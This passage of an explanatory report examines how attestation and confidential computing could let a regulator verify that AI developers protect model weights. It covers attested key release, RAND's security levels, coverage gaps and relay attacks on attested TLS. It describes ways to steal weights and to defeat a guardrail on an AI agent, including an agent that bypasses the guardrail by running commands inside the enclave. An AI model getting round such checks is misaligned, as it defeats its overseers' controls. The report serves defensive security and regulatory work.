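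In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system. Components that an attacker could use to steal user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple also planned to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which would remove some of the limits of testing on a Mac. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

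An AI developer could copy much of this arrangement for its storage servers, though probably with a few vetted reviewers in place of the public. The reviewers would need to check for different things, because PCC's published guarantees concern users' data. A server could delete every user's message immediately and still let an administrator copy the model.

### A safeguard that runs may not work

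Attestation can show that a server ran a particular safeguard, but the safeguard may still fail to stop an attack. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this gap can be. They considered a developer who offers an AI agent online and claims to filter its answers through a guardrail, a program that blocks harmful or false output. Users cannot see the developer's server, so they cannot tell whether it runs the guardrail.

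The proposed system puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program in a TEE. The TEE measures the wrapper, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's input and the answer. The user checks the measurement against the wrapper's public source code to confirm that the answer passed through this guardrail, while the agent stays secret.

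In tests, Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification detected every change. Running in the TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25 to 38 percent slower.

The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof. On a set of toxic and harmless chat messages, it recognised 54 percent of the unsafe ones. It would let the rest through, each with a valid proof. Of the messages it flagged, 41 percent were safe.

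The guardrail's code has to be public so that users can check its measurement, which lets a dishonest developer practise against a private copy until harmful answers get through. The agent is also an unmeasured input, like the database in the two-server example. If the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to text instructions that cannot run as code, and warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

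The same gap would exist on a storage server. Suppose a measured program blocks any employee who copies more than 10 gigabytes in a day. Attestation could show that the program ran all year, but an employee could still steal a 400-gigabyte model in 45 days by copying 9 gigabytes a day. To discover this weakness, a regulator would need the program's limit and the results of simulated thefts.

### Why approval needs an expiry date

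Software can become insecure without changing. Suppose an auditor approves version 8 of a storage program on 1 March, and researchers publish a serious flaw in it on 10 March. The developer releases version 9 two days later. Version 8 still has the same hash, so a verifier with an old list of reference values would accept it in December. An employee who wanted to steal the weights could reinstall version 8 and exploit the published flaw.

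WhatsApp's system originally had this weakness, because approvals in its log never expired. Hess and colleagues suggested that phones could require a minimum version number and that Meta could renew each approval every 24 hours. Meta introduced expiry dates but made approvals for VM images last three weeks. If it had renewed an approval the day before a flaw became public, phones could have accepted the vulnerable image for another 20 days.

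A shorter expiry period reduces this exposure but makes the system more fragile. With a 24-hour limit, a two-day fault in the approval service would leave compliant servers without valid approval. A regulator could combine a moderate expiry period with the power to withdraw a reference value immediately. For a minor flaw, it might give the developer a few days to update its servers, so that they do not all have to shut down at the same time.

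Renewal also has to include a check for newly discovered flaws, because the expiry date provides no protection against them if an automatic process extends every approval. The developer should keep a list of all components in each release, known as a software bill of materials, and someone should compare it with newly published flaws before renewing.

Deciding whether a measured configuration is secure may require judgement. The auditors found that Meta used a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a known flaw that could reveal information through tiny differences in timing. Meta kept it because the latest version was significantly slower and it saw no practical way to exploit the flaw. Hess and colleagues agreed that the flaw did not directly affect the functions in use, but warned that confidential VMs are unusually sensitive to such leaks. A regulator could accept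 such an exception for a storage server if the developer recorded its reasons and the approval expired on a fixed date, or sooner if someone published a working attack.

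## What would attestation of a weight-storage system look like?

Attestation is most informative about stored weights when the developer stores only encrypted copies and a key service gives the decryption key only to machines whose attestation shows they are running approved software. This arrangement is called attested key release. A server running other software can still copy the encrypted file, but it doesn't receive the key needed to read the weights.

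### How a host obtains the key

The security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, worked out such a design with the AI developer Anthropic. Their *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) uses "enclave" to mean a TEE and the program inside it.

The design can use two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can sit on the same disk as the weights, because nobody can use it without the master key, which stays in the key service. The exchange then works like this:

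1. The host starts the enclave, which can communicate with the outside only through a fixed tunnel to the host.
2. The host copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key into the enclave.
3. The enclave creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the enclave's measurement and the temporary public key.
4. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service through the host, and sends the document and the encrypted data key.
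5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its release policy, the set of conditions a machine must meet.
6. If everything matches, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it.
7. The enclave recovers the data key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The host carries all these messages but can't use them, because the signature covers the temporary public key. If the host replayed an old document, the key service might respond, but only the enclave that created the document would have the private key needed to read the response.

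A key service that releases the key to an enclave in debug mode can undo these protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can then probably decrypt the weights outside the TEE as well.

The program in the enclave is a general-purpose loader that contains neither weights nor secrets, so a developer can show its source code to an auditor without revealing the model. The same loader can run many models and may rarely need changes, so one audit could remain useful for a long time. The auditor's main task is to confirm that the loader never sends decrypted weights back through the tunnel.

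### Who can change the release policy

Anyone who can edit the release policy can in effect read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service, and an administrator's power differs in each.

| Place | Main advantage | What an administrator with editing rights could do |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the developer's account | Some providers have built-in support for checking enclaves | Add a rule that lets their own account decrypt the weights |
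| A server that the developer runs | An attacker needs more than a stolen cloud account | Change the policy or the software on that server, unless someone else checks it |
| Inside the TEE | The TEE creates the key and never lets it out | Start a changed version, which would have a different measurement and no key |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option and the easiest to subvert. Suppose an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud. The attacker could find the encrypted weights in a storage folder, look up which key protects them, change that key's access policy to admit the attacker's own account, and decrypt the file. Every storage server would still return valid attestation throughout the attack. The cloud provider also has access to the key service and could bypass the policy without taking over the developer's account.

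According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, running the key service on the developer's own server removes the risk that an attacker edits the policy. That claim is reasonable if the attacker has only the cloud account. But their paper treats the model's owner as the party to protect, whereas a regulator is examining that owner. An administrator of the server could still change the policy or copy the master key. The developer also has to build a secure key service, protect its network connection and write the code that checks attestation documents, and each of these is easy to get wrong.

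Placing the key service inside the TEE gives the regulator the strongest evidence, if the measurement covers the policy. If the service read its policy from an unmeasured file, an administrator could change the rules without changing the measurement. This option is also the hardest to run. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key service has to keep the key in encrypted memory and never shut down. To avoid losing the key in a power failure, a developer could run several such enclaves in different buildings and let them pass the key to one another after checking each other's attestation.

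Dividing control among organisations is another way to limit administrators. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for companies that run someone else's model on their own servers, assigns the release policy and the audit of key releases to a separate "key-release authority" that doesn't administer the host. The platform's operator doesn't control the keys. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design still fails if an attacker compromises the authority's administrator. If one developer filled all these roles, the regulator would lose the benefit of separating them.

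Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions a related idea, in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. For example, the developer and an outside auditor could each hold half of the key. A host would need both halves, so the developer could not release the key by editing its own policy. However, an outage at the auditor would stop new hosts from starting.

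### RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5

RAND includes confidential computing in its benchmark from SL4 upwards, with the qualification "when available". It sets three conditions:

- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and nothing outside the TEE stores it.
- The TEE runs only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance. This code may output the model's responses, but not the weights, the key or anything else.

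Current hardware does not meet the condition on physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs lacked protection against them, and AMD and Intel still exclude them from the threats their processors are meant to withstand. A developer could therefore present valid attestation from these chips and still fall short of SL4.

The condition on keys is harder to apply to a model that runs on many hosts. Read strictly, it would stop a key service from sending one key to thousands of TEEs, so each host would have to encrypt its own copy of the weights with its own key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret it as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the TEE. A regulator would have to specify whether one attested TEE may send a key to another. The paper's agreement with RAND about confidential computing is not independent support, since Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav,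 co-wrote the RAND report.

At SL5, RAND offers a choice between two kinds of storage. The first is a completely isolated network from which at most 50 gigabytes of data may leave per month, so copying a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months. The second is a specialised security module that holds the weights themselves, not just their key. Its hardware would allow inference and limited fine-tuning but would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such module in 2024. It also asked for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels, so a regulator would need to write its own requirement.

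SL5 also rules out any backup method for recovering a lost key. This removes one way for thieves to get the key, but if the key is lost, the data it encrypts can't be recovered. A failure in the key service could therefore destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### A case with 12 storage servers and 2,000 hosts

Suppose a developer stores an encrypted 2-terabyte model on 12 storage servers and serves it from 2,000 hosts with eight GPUs each. One key service, running in a confidential VM, holds the master key. The developer restarts each host every ten days on average, so the key service releases the data key about 200 times a day.

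The regulator could request evidence from every machine. A single round would produce 12 reports from the storage servers, 2,000 from the hosts' processors and 16,000 from the GPUs. Instead, it can check the key service, which already examines every host before releasing the key. The release policy might require all of the following:

- the measurement of one of two approved loader versions;
- debugging off and no migration agent;
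- at least a stated version of the processor's firmware;
- a processor on the developer's list of 2,000 hosts;
- valid reports from eight GPUs in confidential mode.

The regulator, or a laboratory working for it, would then receive four items:

| Item | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Release policy | Which machines may receive the key | Whether the key service enforces the policy |
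| Attestation of the key service | That approved software is running and enforces this policy | Whether another copy of the key exists |
| Reference values, with the audit reports behind them | Which software the measurements in the policy stand for | Flaws that the auditors missed |
| Release log | Which machines received the key, and when | What each machine did with the weights afterwards |

None of the four is sufficient alone. For example, a strict policy is worthless if the key service doesn't enforce it, and even a well-built key service offers no protection if its policy admits everyone.

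To find out whether another copy of the key exists, the auditor should examine how the key service obtained it. If the approved software generates the master key itself and has no function for importing or exporting it, then the key was created in the TEE and has stayed there. If an engineer generated the key on a laptop and uploaded it, no later attestation can show that the laptop's copy is gone.

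### Why the key service matters more than the disks

A report from a storage server is evidence about a machine that holds only ciphertext. The 2,000 hosts hold the readable weights, and the key service decides which machines can join them. The difference becomes clear from what each kind of evidence would reveal about five events:

| Event | Reports from the 12 storage servers | Evidence from the key service |
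|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the encrypted file | May reveal unfamiliar software | No change, and the thief has no key |
| An administrator adds a rule that admits an unprotected server | No change | The policy's hash changes |
| Someone starts an approved loader on an unlisted machine | No change | The key service refuses, and the log records the attempt |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the loader on an approved host | No change | No change |
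| An engineer keeps an unencrypted copy from training | No change | No change |

The evidence also has to cover the time between checks. An administrator could add a rule at 2 a.m., release the key to an unprotected server and restore the old policy by 3 a.m. To reveal this, the key service can extend a register with the policy's hash every time someone changes the policy. The register would then reflect both changes, even though the policy looks the same the next morning. If the policy is part of the start-up image, changing it requires a restart, so the regulator needs evidence of restarts instead.

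Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key so that the developer can trace illicit decryption. In the example, the log should contain about 6,000 key releases over 30 days. If it contains 6,040 and the maintenance records explain only 6,000, the developer would have to explain the other 40, which might come from unrecorded crashes or from someone who wanted the weights for another purpose. To prevent anyone from deleting entries without detection, the key service can link them with the extend rule and include the latest digest in its attestation.

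For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load the weights. This would suit a model that the developer has stored but doesn't serve, rather than a service that releases a key every seven minutes. Any key release for the stored model would stand out.

### After the key has left

A host that has received the key can keep the decrypted weights until it restarts. If the developer removes a flawed loader from the policy on Monday, a host that started on Sunday will keep running that loader. The developer therefore also has to restart those hosts, and the regulator can check the log for new key releases to them.

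Forgetting to edit the policy is worse, because if the policy still accepts a retired loader with a serious flaw, an attacker who controls a host can start that version, let it obtain the key and exploit the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". A regulator's laboratory can find this weakness without visiting the data centre by comparing the measurements in the policy with the developer's list of retired versions.

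The storage servers still need protection, because a thief may be able to decrypt a stolen copy later. If a thief copies the encrypted file in March and the data key leaks in September, the thief can read the March copy, even if the stored file was encrypted with a new key in April. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one key for too many copies or models, since a single leak would expose them all.

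### Where unencrypted weights exist

The exchange protects weights only once the developer has encrypted them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and leave training, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) outside it. A regulator needs to follow the weights through all these stages:

| Stage | Where plaintext may exist outside a TEE | How the developer could reduce the risk |
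|---|---|---|
| Training | The memory of every training server and its accelerators | Train inside TEEs or on an isolated network |
| Checkpoints, the copies saved during training | Training storage | Encrypt each copy before it leaves the training server |
| Fine-tuning | The servers that adjust the model, and the new version they save | Allow only fixed fine-tuning operations inside a TEE |
| Research access | Servers on which researchers inspect the weights | Use an isolated network or limit the output |
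| Backups | Any copy made before encryption | Back up only encrypted files, separately from the keys |
| Serving | Accelerators without a TEE, and their connections to the host | Use accelerators with confidential mode |

Checkpoints are easy to overlook. A 90-day training run that saves one every six hours produces 360 of them. Someone who stole a checkpoint from day 89 would have almost everything the run had produced, even if the developer had encrypted the final version. Deleting old checkpoints reduces the number of targets, but the key service's evidence doesn't show whether anyone deleted them.

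Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to close the gap between training and serving. The developer can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has made an encrypted copy. Or it can train inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so that even its own staff never have direct access. The first option is easier, but the regulator has to trust the developer's word, because no attestation can prove that nobody kept a copy. Training in a TEE would provide better evidence but would slow training, as the Blackwell tests described earlier showed.

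Research access is the most awkward stage. According to RAND, popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights, which already conflicts with the SL3 benchmark. RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a server that can return only a little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, copying 2 terabytes would take about 570 years, and copying a compressed version a quarter of that size would take more than 140 years.

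If software enforces this limit, an auditor can examine the program and attestation can confirm that it is running. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through a low-bandwidth cable. A measurement of the server's software would not cover the cable, so an inspector would have to look at it.

Even serving may expose plaintext weights, because many accelerators have no TEE. A developer can attach such an accelerator to a TEE on the main processor, either by letting only the TEE communicate with it or by treating the entire VM as the TEE, but the weights then travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this approach "is not airtight" and may allow some attacks. In the example, 500 hosts with such accelerators would need a separate rule in the release policy, and the regulator should see how many keys the service released under that rule.

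### Research designs and systems in use

Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it was working on a system of this kind, but said the research was at an early stage and did not say when the system would be ready. In Anthropic's version, most of the inference software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often. A small loader in a separate VM decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. A TPM measures the loader's start-up, and a key server releases the keys only if the result is acceptable.

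This version would give a regulator weaker evidence than a confidential VM with a confidential GPU. Anthropic wrote that the technology for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator was not yet well established. In the meantime, it planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings. The regulator would therefore need evidence from those providers too.

The loader accepts any accelerator program that Anthropic's build server has signed. The signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the program. The loader's measurement can therefore stay the same while those programs change. An auditor would have to examine the review process and the build server's security, because a signed program that returned weights as its output could defeat the design.

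Anthropic's more recent risk report, from February 2026, lists ten notable controls for protecting weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, hardware security keys and a list of permitted software on employees' devices. The ten do not include attestation or confidential computing. Anthropic may still have been using them, since its *Activating ASL3 Protections* counts more than 100 controls in total. ASL-3 is the company's own tier of stronger safeguards, and its threat model excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods. RAND's conditions for confidential computing begin at the level meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups, so their absence from an ASL-3 list would not be surprising.

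The February list may also be out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes how offensive cyber capabilities drove changes to several parts of the August report, including its appendix on weight security. A regulator should ask Anthropic which of its servers now need attestation to obtain a key.

Cohere already offers a product, Model Vault Encrypted, in which the customer's software checks an attestation before sending any data. But Cohere's *Security Model* promises to hide customers' prompts and responses from Cohere and the cloud provider, which is a different goal from protecting the weights. Apple's and WhatsApp's systems, described earlier, also use attestation to protect users' data.

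| System | Status | What it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Published reference design | Weights and users' data |
| Anthropic's trusted loader | In development in June 2025 | Weights and users' data |
| NVIDIA's confidential VM design | Reference design for other companies | Weights and users' data on another company's servers |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Commercial product | Customers' prompts and responses |
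| Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing | In use | Users' data |

Developers that rent servers can already get the components for a weight-storage system. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing in their clouds, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and some cloud key services can check an enclave's attestation. NVIDIA describes sending model decryption keys to a confidential VM after attestation succeeds. A developer that uses attested servers for its customers' privacy could add this step for its weights, starting with hosts whose accelerators support it.

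## Does the evidence cover every machine that can read the weights?

Attestation alone cannot show that the evidence covers every machine that can read the weights, because a verifier receives evidence only from machines that it queries and that respond. Coverage is the number of attested systems divided by the number of systems that can read the weights. Attestation provides the numerator, but for the denominator the regulator usually starts from a list that the developer wrote. If that list leaves out some systems, the calculated coverage can still be 100%, and the regulator cannot tell from that figure that any are missing.

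Gloria Z, who wrote her post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats completeness as a separate problem. A company's declarations also have to be accurate and comply with the agreed policy, and attestation can help with both. Completeness requires an upper limit on whatever the company has left out. For model weights, there are three gaps to consider:

| Gap | Example | Why the evidence still looks normal |
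|---|---|---|
| A machine missing from the list | A test server that holds an old backup | Nobody requests a report from it |
| A second VM beside the attested one | The host starts another VM with different software | Each VM's report covers only that VM |
| A copy from before attestation began | An engineer's copy of a training checkpoint | Reports describe the software on a machine, not where files went earlier |

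### A second virtual machine on the same host

The processor isolates confidential VMs from one another, so the attested VM cannot detect what other VMs on the same machine are doing. Its report would look the same whether it ran alone or beside ten others.

Attested key release reduces the risk, because a second VM with unapproved software doesn't receive the key to decrypt the weights. That VM becomes dangerous if it gets unencrypted weights from somewhere else, such as an engineer's copy. The server would still pass every check, but the developer could use it to run the model without any of the approved safeguards.

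A regulator can narrow this gap by also asking for a TPM quote from the host. If the quote identifies an audited hypervisor that records every VM it starts, the record should include the second VM, provided the owner hasn't tampered with the host. The attested VM can also show that it controls all the server's GPUs, which would leave the second VM without one for the time being. But the second VM could still store or copy weights, which doesn't require a GPU.

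### Why weights are harder to protect than a compute limit

Gloria Z estimates how much a small gap in coverage could hide. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the operator secretly uses 1 percent of that capacity:

10,000 × 0.01 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Her result is about 100 days, and she calls the calculation very rough. The total of 10^24 operations is the "strict threshold" in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

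A compute limit can still work if the uncounted share of capacity is small enough. If only 0.1 percent went uncounted, reaching the same total would take more than three years. Inspectors who examined 100 randomly chosen GPUs a day would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the 100 diverted GPUs on the first day, and a 99.9 percent chance within a week. This assumes that all 10,000 GPUs are on the list and that inspectors can recognise a diverted one.

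A thief needs only one copy of the weights. If one of 10,000 listed servers holds a forgotten plaintext copy, the same daily sample has a 1 percent chance of including that server, and inspectors would need 69 days to have an even chance of finding it. A thief copying a 2-terabyte model at 200 megabytes per second would need less than three hours. If the developer has forgotten the server itself, it is probably missing from the list, in which case the sample can never include it.

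The threat of discovery also works better in one of the two cases than in the other. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, that a cheater who wants to stay hidden is much easier to defend against than an open attacker, because a single failure exposes the cheater's whole scheme. This fits a developer that conceals a training run for months better than it fits a thief, who may not care about discovery once the copied weights have left the building.

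### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A complete list is still not enough if the verifier cannot tell which machine it is connected to. Computers usually protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, explain that such protocols establish trust in the other side's network name but give no assurance about its software. An attestation report identifies the software, but it is a signed file that any machine can pass on, so it does not show which machine sent it.

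Attested TLS is meant to tie the attestation report to the encrypted connection. If the tie is weak, a verifier can receive a genuine report from one machine while its connection ends at another. Researchers call this a relay attack. In a diversion attack, someone redirects a connection meant for a particular provider to a compromised machine. According to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an IETF draft on attestation security, an attacker with the attestation key of any machine in the world may be able to do this.

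A dishonest developer could use a relay to pass off one well-configured server's reports as coming from several badly configured ones. An outside attacker would more likely use a relay against the key service. If the service accepted an approved host's report over a connection that ended at the attacker's machine, it could send the attacker the key for the weights.

### The 2026 findings on attested TLS

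In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection. All seven deliver the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on their encryption keys. The researchers modelled each one in ProVerif, a tool that checks whether a protocol has the security properties its designers claim, and found that none prevented relay attacks.

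One of the methods that failed combines the verifier's nonce with the server's public key. The confidential VMs described earlier use the same method to tie a report to a connection. It relies on the matching private key staying inside the VM. If that key leaks, the report remains valid but no longer shows who is at the other end. Sardar and colleagues mention poor random numbers, a cloned VM and defective software as possible causes of a leak. The processor signs whatever public key the VM supplies, without checking how the VM generated it or whether anyone else has the private key.

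Researchers disagree about how likely such a leak is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way for organisations to vouch for their own machines. It assumes that the key leaks only through a physical attack, and that robust forms of attested TLS prevent relays by tying the report to the server's certificate. Sardar and colleagues state that the failures they found need no physical access. A cautious regulator would assume that a software fault can expose the key, because that could happen to an honest developer with well-guarded buildings.

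The findings affect several products and projects. WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which protects containerised software, use the method with the nonce and the public key. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on confidential data, also used it, as did a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. Privasys, another supplier, published advisories about its own software.

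| Implementation | Status in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw; its vulnerability entry, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype | Archived in July after a finding that it was vulnerable |
| Privasys | Moved two components to attestation after the handshake on 4 September |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on 29 July but remained vulnerable |
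| Meta's Private Processing | Remained vulnerable |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* supports part of this account. It describes the researchers' January 2026 presentation to the IETF and lists the company's own product among the vulnerable ones. Sardar and colleagues count 14 official entries, but at least three of them describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, so the count is a poor guide to the size of the problem. A later Cocos AI advisory, rated 9.1, describes a basic error that a regulator's laboratory could test for in an afternoon. The software could accept AMD evidence with an empty report data field, so nothing tied the evidence to the connection.

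SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* presented the findings as a possible flaw in the foundations of confidential computing. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, accepts the research but argues that it broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. The technical results support Anjuna on this point. A regulator that receives a signed report by another route can still check the signature and measurements, but must confirm separately which machine produced them.

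### What the IETF has done

The IETF set up SEAT, a working group on attested TLS, on 9 October 2025, according to the Internet Society's *New Working Groups*. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, requires the new protocol to combine attestation with TLS's normal check of the server's identity. Under the charter, the group also plans mathematical analysis while it writes the standard, so that researchers can find flaws before companies build products on it.

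The group initially left open the option of attestation during the handshake. *SEAT*, the IETF's minutes of a November 2025 meeting, records an area director telling participants to pick the best solution and excluding nothing at that stage. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn in July 2026. A successor adds attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say this may prevent relays but makes the attestation during the handshake an unnecessary complication.

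They recommend attestation after the handshake, tied to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar proposes his team's own design of this kind, so he has an interest in the outcome. The design was still undergoing formal analysis. By September 2026, the working group had adopted only a document on use cases, and the IETF still listed the rival protocols as individual drafts. A regulator therefore had no finished standard to require.

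In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose TLSLatch, which aims to fix the problem without changing existing applications. It attests that the server's temporary TLS key originated in the confidential VM, and it holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds, so the client doesn't send its secrets before then.

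Until a standard exists, a key service can also reject any report whose chip identifier is not on its list. This would stop diversion to an unlisted machine, but not the relay of a genuine report from a listed one. It also brings back the coverage problem, since someone has to compile the list. Sardar and colleagues give five questions that members of the working group had raised, including how a verifier learns which chip identifiers are legitimate.

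### Attestation does not show where a machine is

A chip's signature is the same in a guarded data centre as in a garage. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper that shares its name with the alliance mentioned earlier, points out that standard TEE attestation contains no information about physical location. It proposes a second root of trust from the infrastructure's owner, such as a TPM in the server. The verifier would then need evidence from both the processor and the data centre's owner.

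The proposal treats the data centre as a disinterested third party that would not risk its reputation by tampering with servers. That is plausible if the developer rents its machines from a cloud provider, but if the developer owns the data centre, the second signature comes from the company under examination. TEE Anchor has the same limitation for a regulator. It can show that a machine belongs to the developer, which would expose a diversion to an outsider's server. However, the developer could vouch for a machine in any location.

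Response times could limit how far away a machine can be without relying on its owner's word, but attestation is much too slow for this. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. In the PRA-TLS prototype described earlier, an attested connection typically took more than a second to set up, long enough for a signal to travel around the Earth several times. The chip would have to answer a much faster challenge, which an ordinary quote does not provide. A regulator that needs to know the location should send someone to look or ask a party that the developer does not control.

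### Checks that do not rely on the machines' own reports

To estimate the bottom number of the coverage fraction, a regulator needs records and observations from elsewhere. Each source would catch different things:

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records and cloud providers' bills | Servers that the developer bought or rented but left off the list | Ordinary disks and second-hand equipment |
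| Physical inventory | Unlisted servers, disks and backup tapes in the buildings inspected | Second VMs, and equipment in other buildings |
| Key-release log compared with the asset list | Unlisted processors that received the key, and hosts that run the model without having received it | Plaintext copies that nobody is using |
| Power and network monitoring | Large undeclared workloads | An idle server or a disk on a shelf |
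| Network taps | Weights that leave a monitored server through a tapped link | Disks that someone carries out, and earlier copies |

Sales records are useful for checking a developer's list of GPUs because only a few companies make GPUs. Suppose suppliers report selling a developer 16,400 GPUs, but the developer lists 16,000 and disposal records account for another 240. The developer then has to explain the remaining 160, enough for 20 servers with eight GPUs each. If suppliers also provided the chip identifiers, the regulator could check attestation reports against a list that did not come from the developer. This would not work for disks, because anyone can buy one large enough for a 2-terabyte model in a shop.

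A physical inventory can find those disks only in the places inspectors search, so the search would have to include spare-parts rooms, backup archives and offices as well as the main server halls. Inspectors should also choose some equipment on the floor and check that it is on the list, since checking only that every listed server exists would never reveal an unlisted one.

The key-release log and the list of hosts are worth checking against each other. In the earlier example with 2,000 hosts, a key release to an unlisted processor would mean the list or the release policy is wrong. A listed host that serves the model without any key release would be more alarming, because it must have obtained the weights some other way.

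Gloria Z suggests monitoring power and network traffic, because training and inference leave different patterns in both. She also describes a memory challenge, in which a GPU must complete a calculation within a time limit it can meet only if it already holds certain data. The challenge could show that a GPU holds the declared model instead of an undeclared one, but not that the weights are absent from other machines. Power monitoring could also miss a disk that stores the weights, because it draws only a few watts, or none when unplugged.

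### Recording the traffic outside the servers

Cankaya proposes network taps for an agreement between rival states that would trust neither each other nor each other's chips. The system works like this:

1. A passive splitter copies the light in the optical fibre between a group of AI servers and the outside.
2. A simple tap that nobody can reprogram hashes the copied traffic in small groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
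3. The developer keeps the traffic, or the information needed to reproduce it.
4. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random. The developer supplies the matching traffic to an isolated system inside its own facility.
5. Separate computers, some trusted by the developer and others by the verifier, repeat the declared AI work and check whether it explains the traffic. They release a result only if they agree.

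If a server sent 2 terabytes of stolen weights through the tapped link, the hashes would cover that transfer too. Suppose each hash covered 1 gigabyte and the verifier challenged one in 1,000 at random. The verifier would have about an 86 percent chance of selecting at least one of the transfer's 2,000 hashes. The developer would then have to produce part of the stolen weights or fail the challenge. By that time the thief would already have the weights, so the taps would be more useful for deterring or investigating theft than for blocking it.

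The design also requires that the monitored servers have no other connection to the outside, and that the parties track who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. The taps monitor a group's outside link but not the much faster connections within it, so someone could copy the weights to another disk in the same group without creating a record. A harmless fault could also cause a mismatch, and Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

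The paper is a working draft that invites corrections, and it doesn't explain how to install the system securely. Cankaya expects that, to be politically and commercially acceptable, the system must cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. A domestic regulator may not need the whole arrangement and could start by having an independent party measure how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights.

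Copies made before any of these checks began are the hardest to find. The developer can search its disks and backups for files whose hashes match the weights, but compressing or encrypting a copy changes its hash. A copy on an unplugged disk generates no key requests or network traffic, so the regulator would probably learn about it only if someone who knew of it came forward. For the next model, the regulator could require attestation and traffic records from the first day of training.

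## Which claims about people, networks and procedures stay out of reach?

Attestation cannot show who is using a system, where its cables lead or how staff behave in an emergency. For these, a regulator needs inspections, interviews and exercises. Attestation can show that a server ran software requiring two approvals or that a network switch ran approved firmware, and it can help date some events.

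### Sorting the SL5 draft's requirements

The SL5 draft is a useful test because it lists the measures a developer would need to defend against the most capable states. It was published by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach that level of security by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

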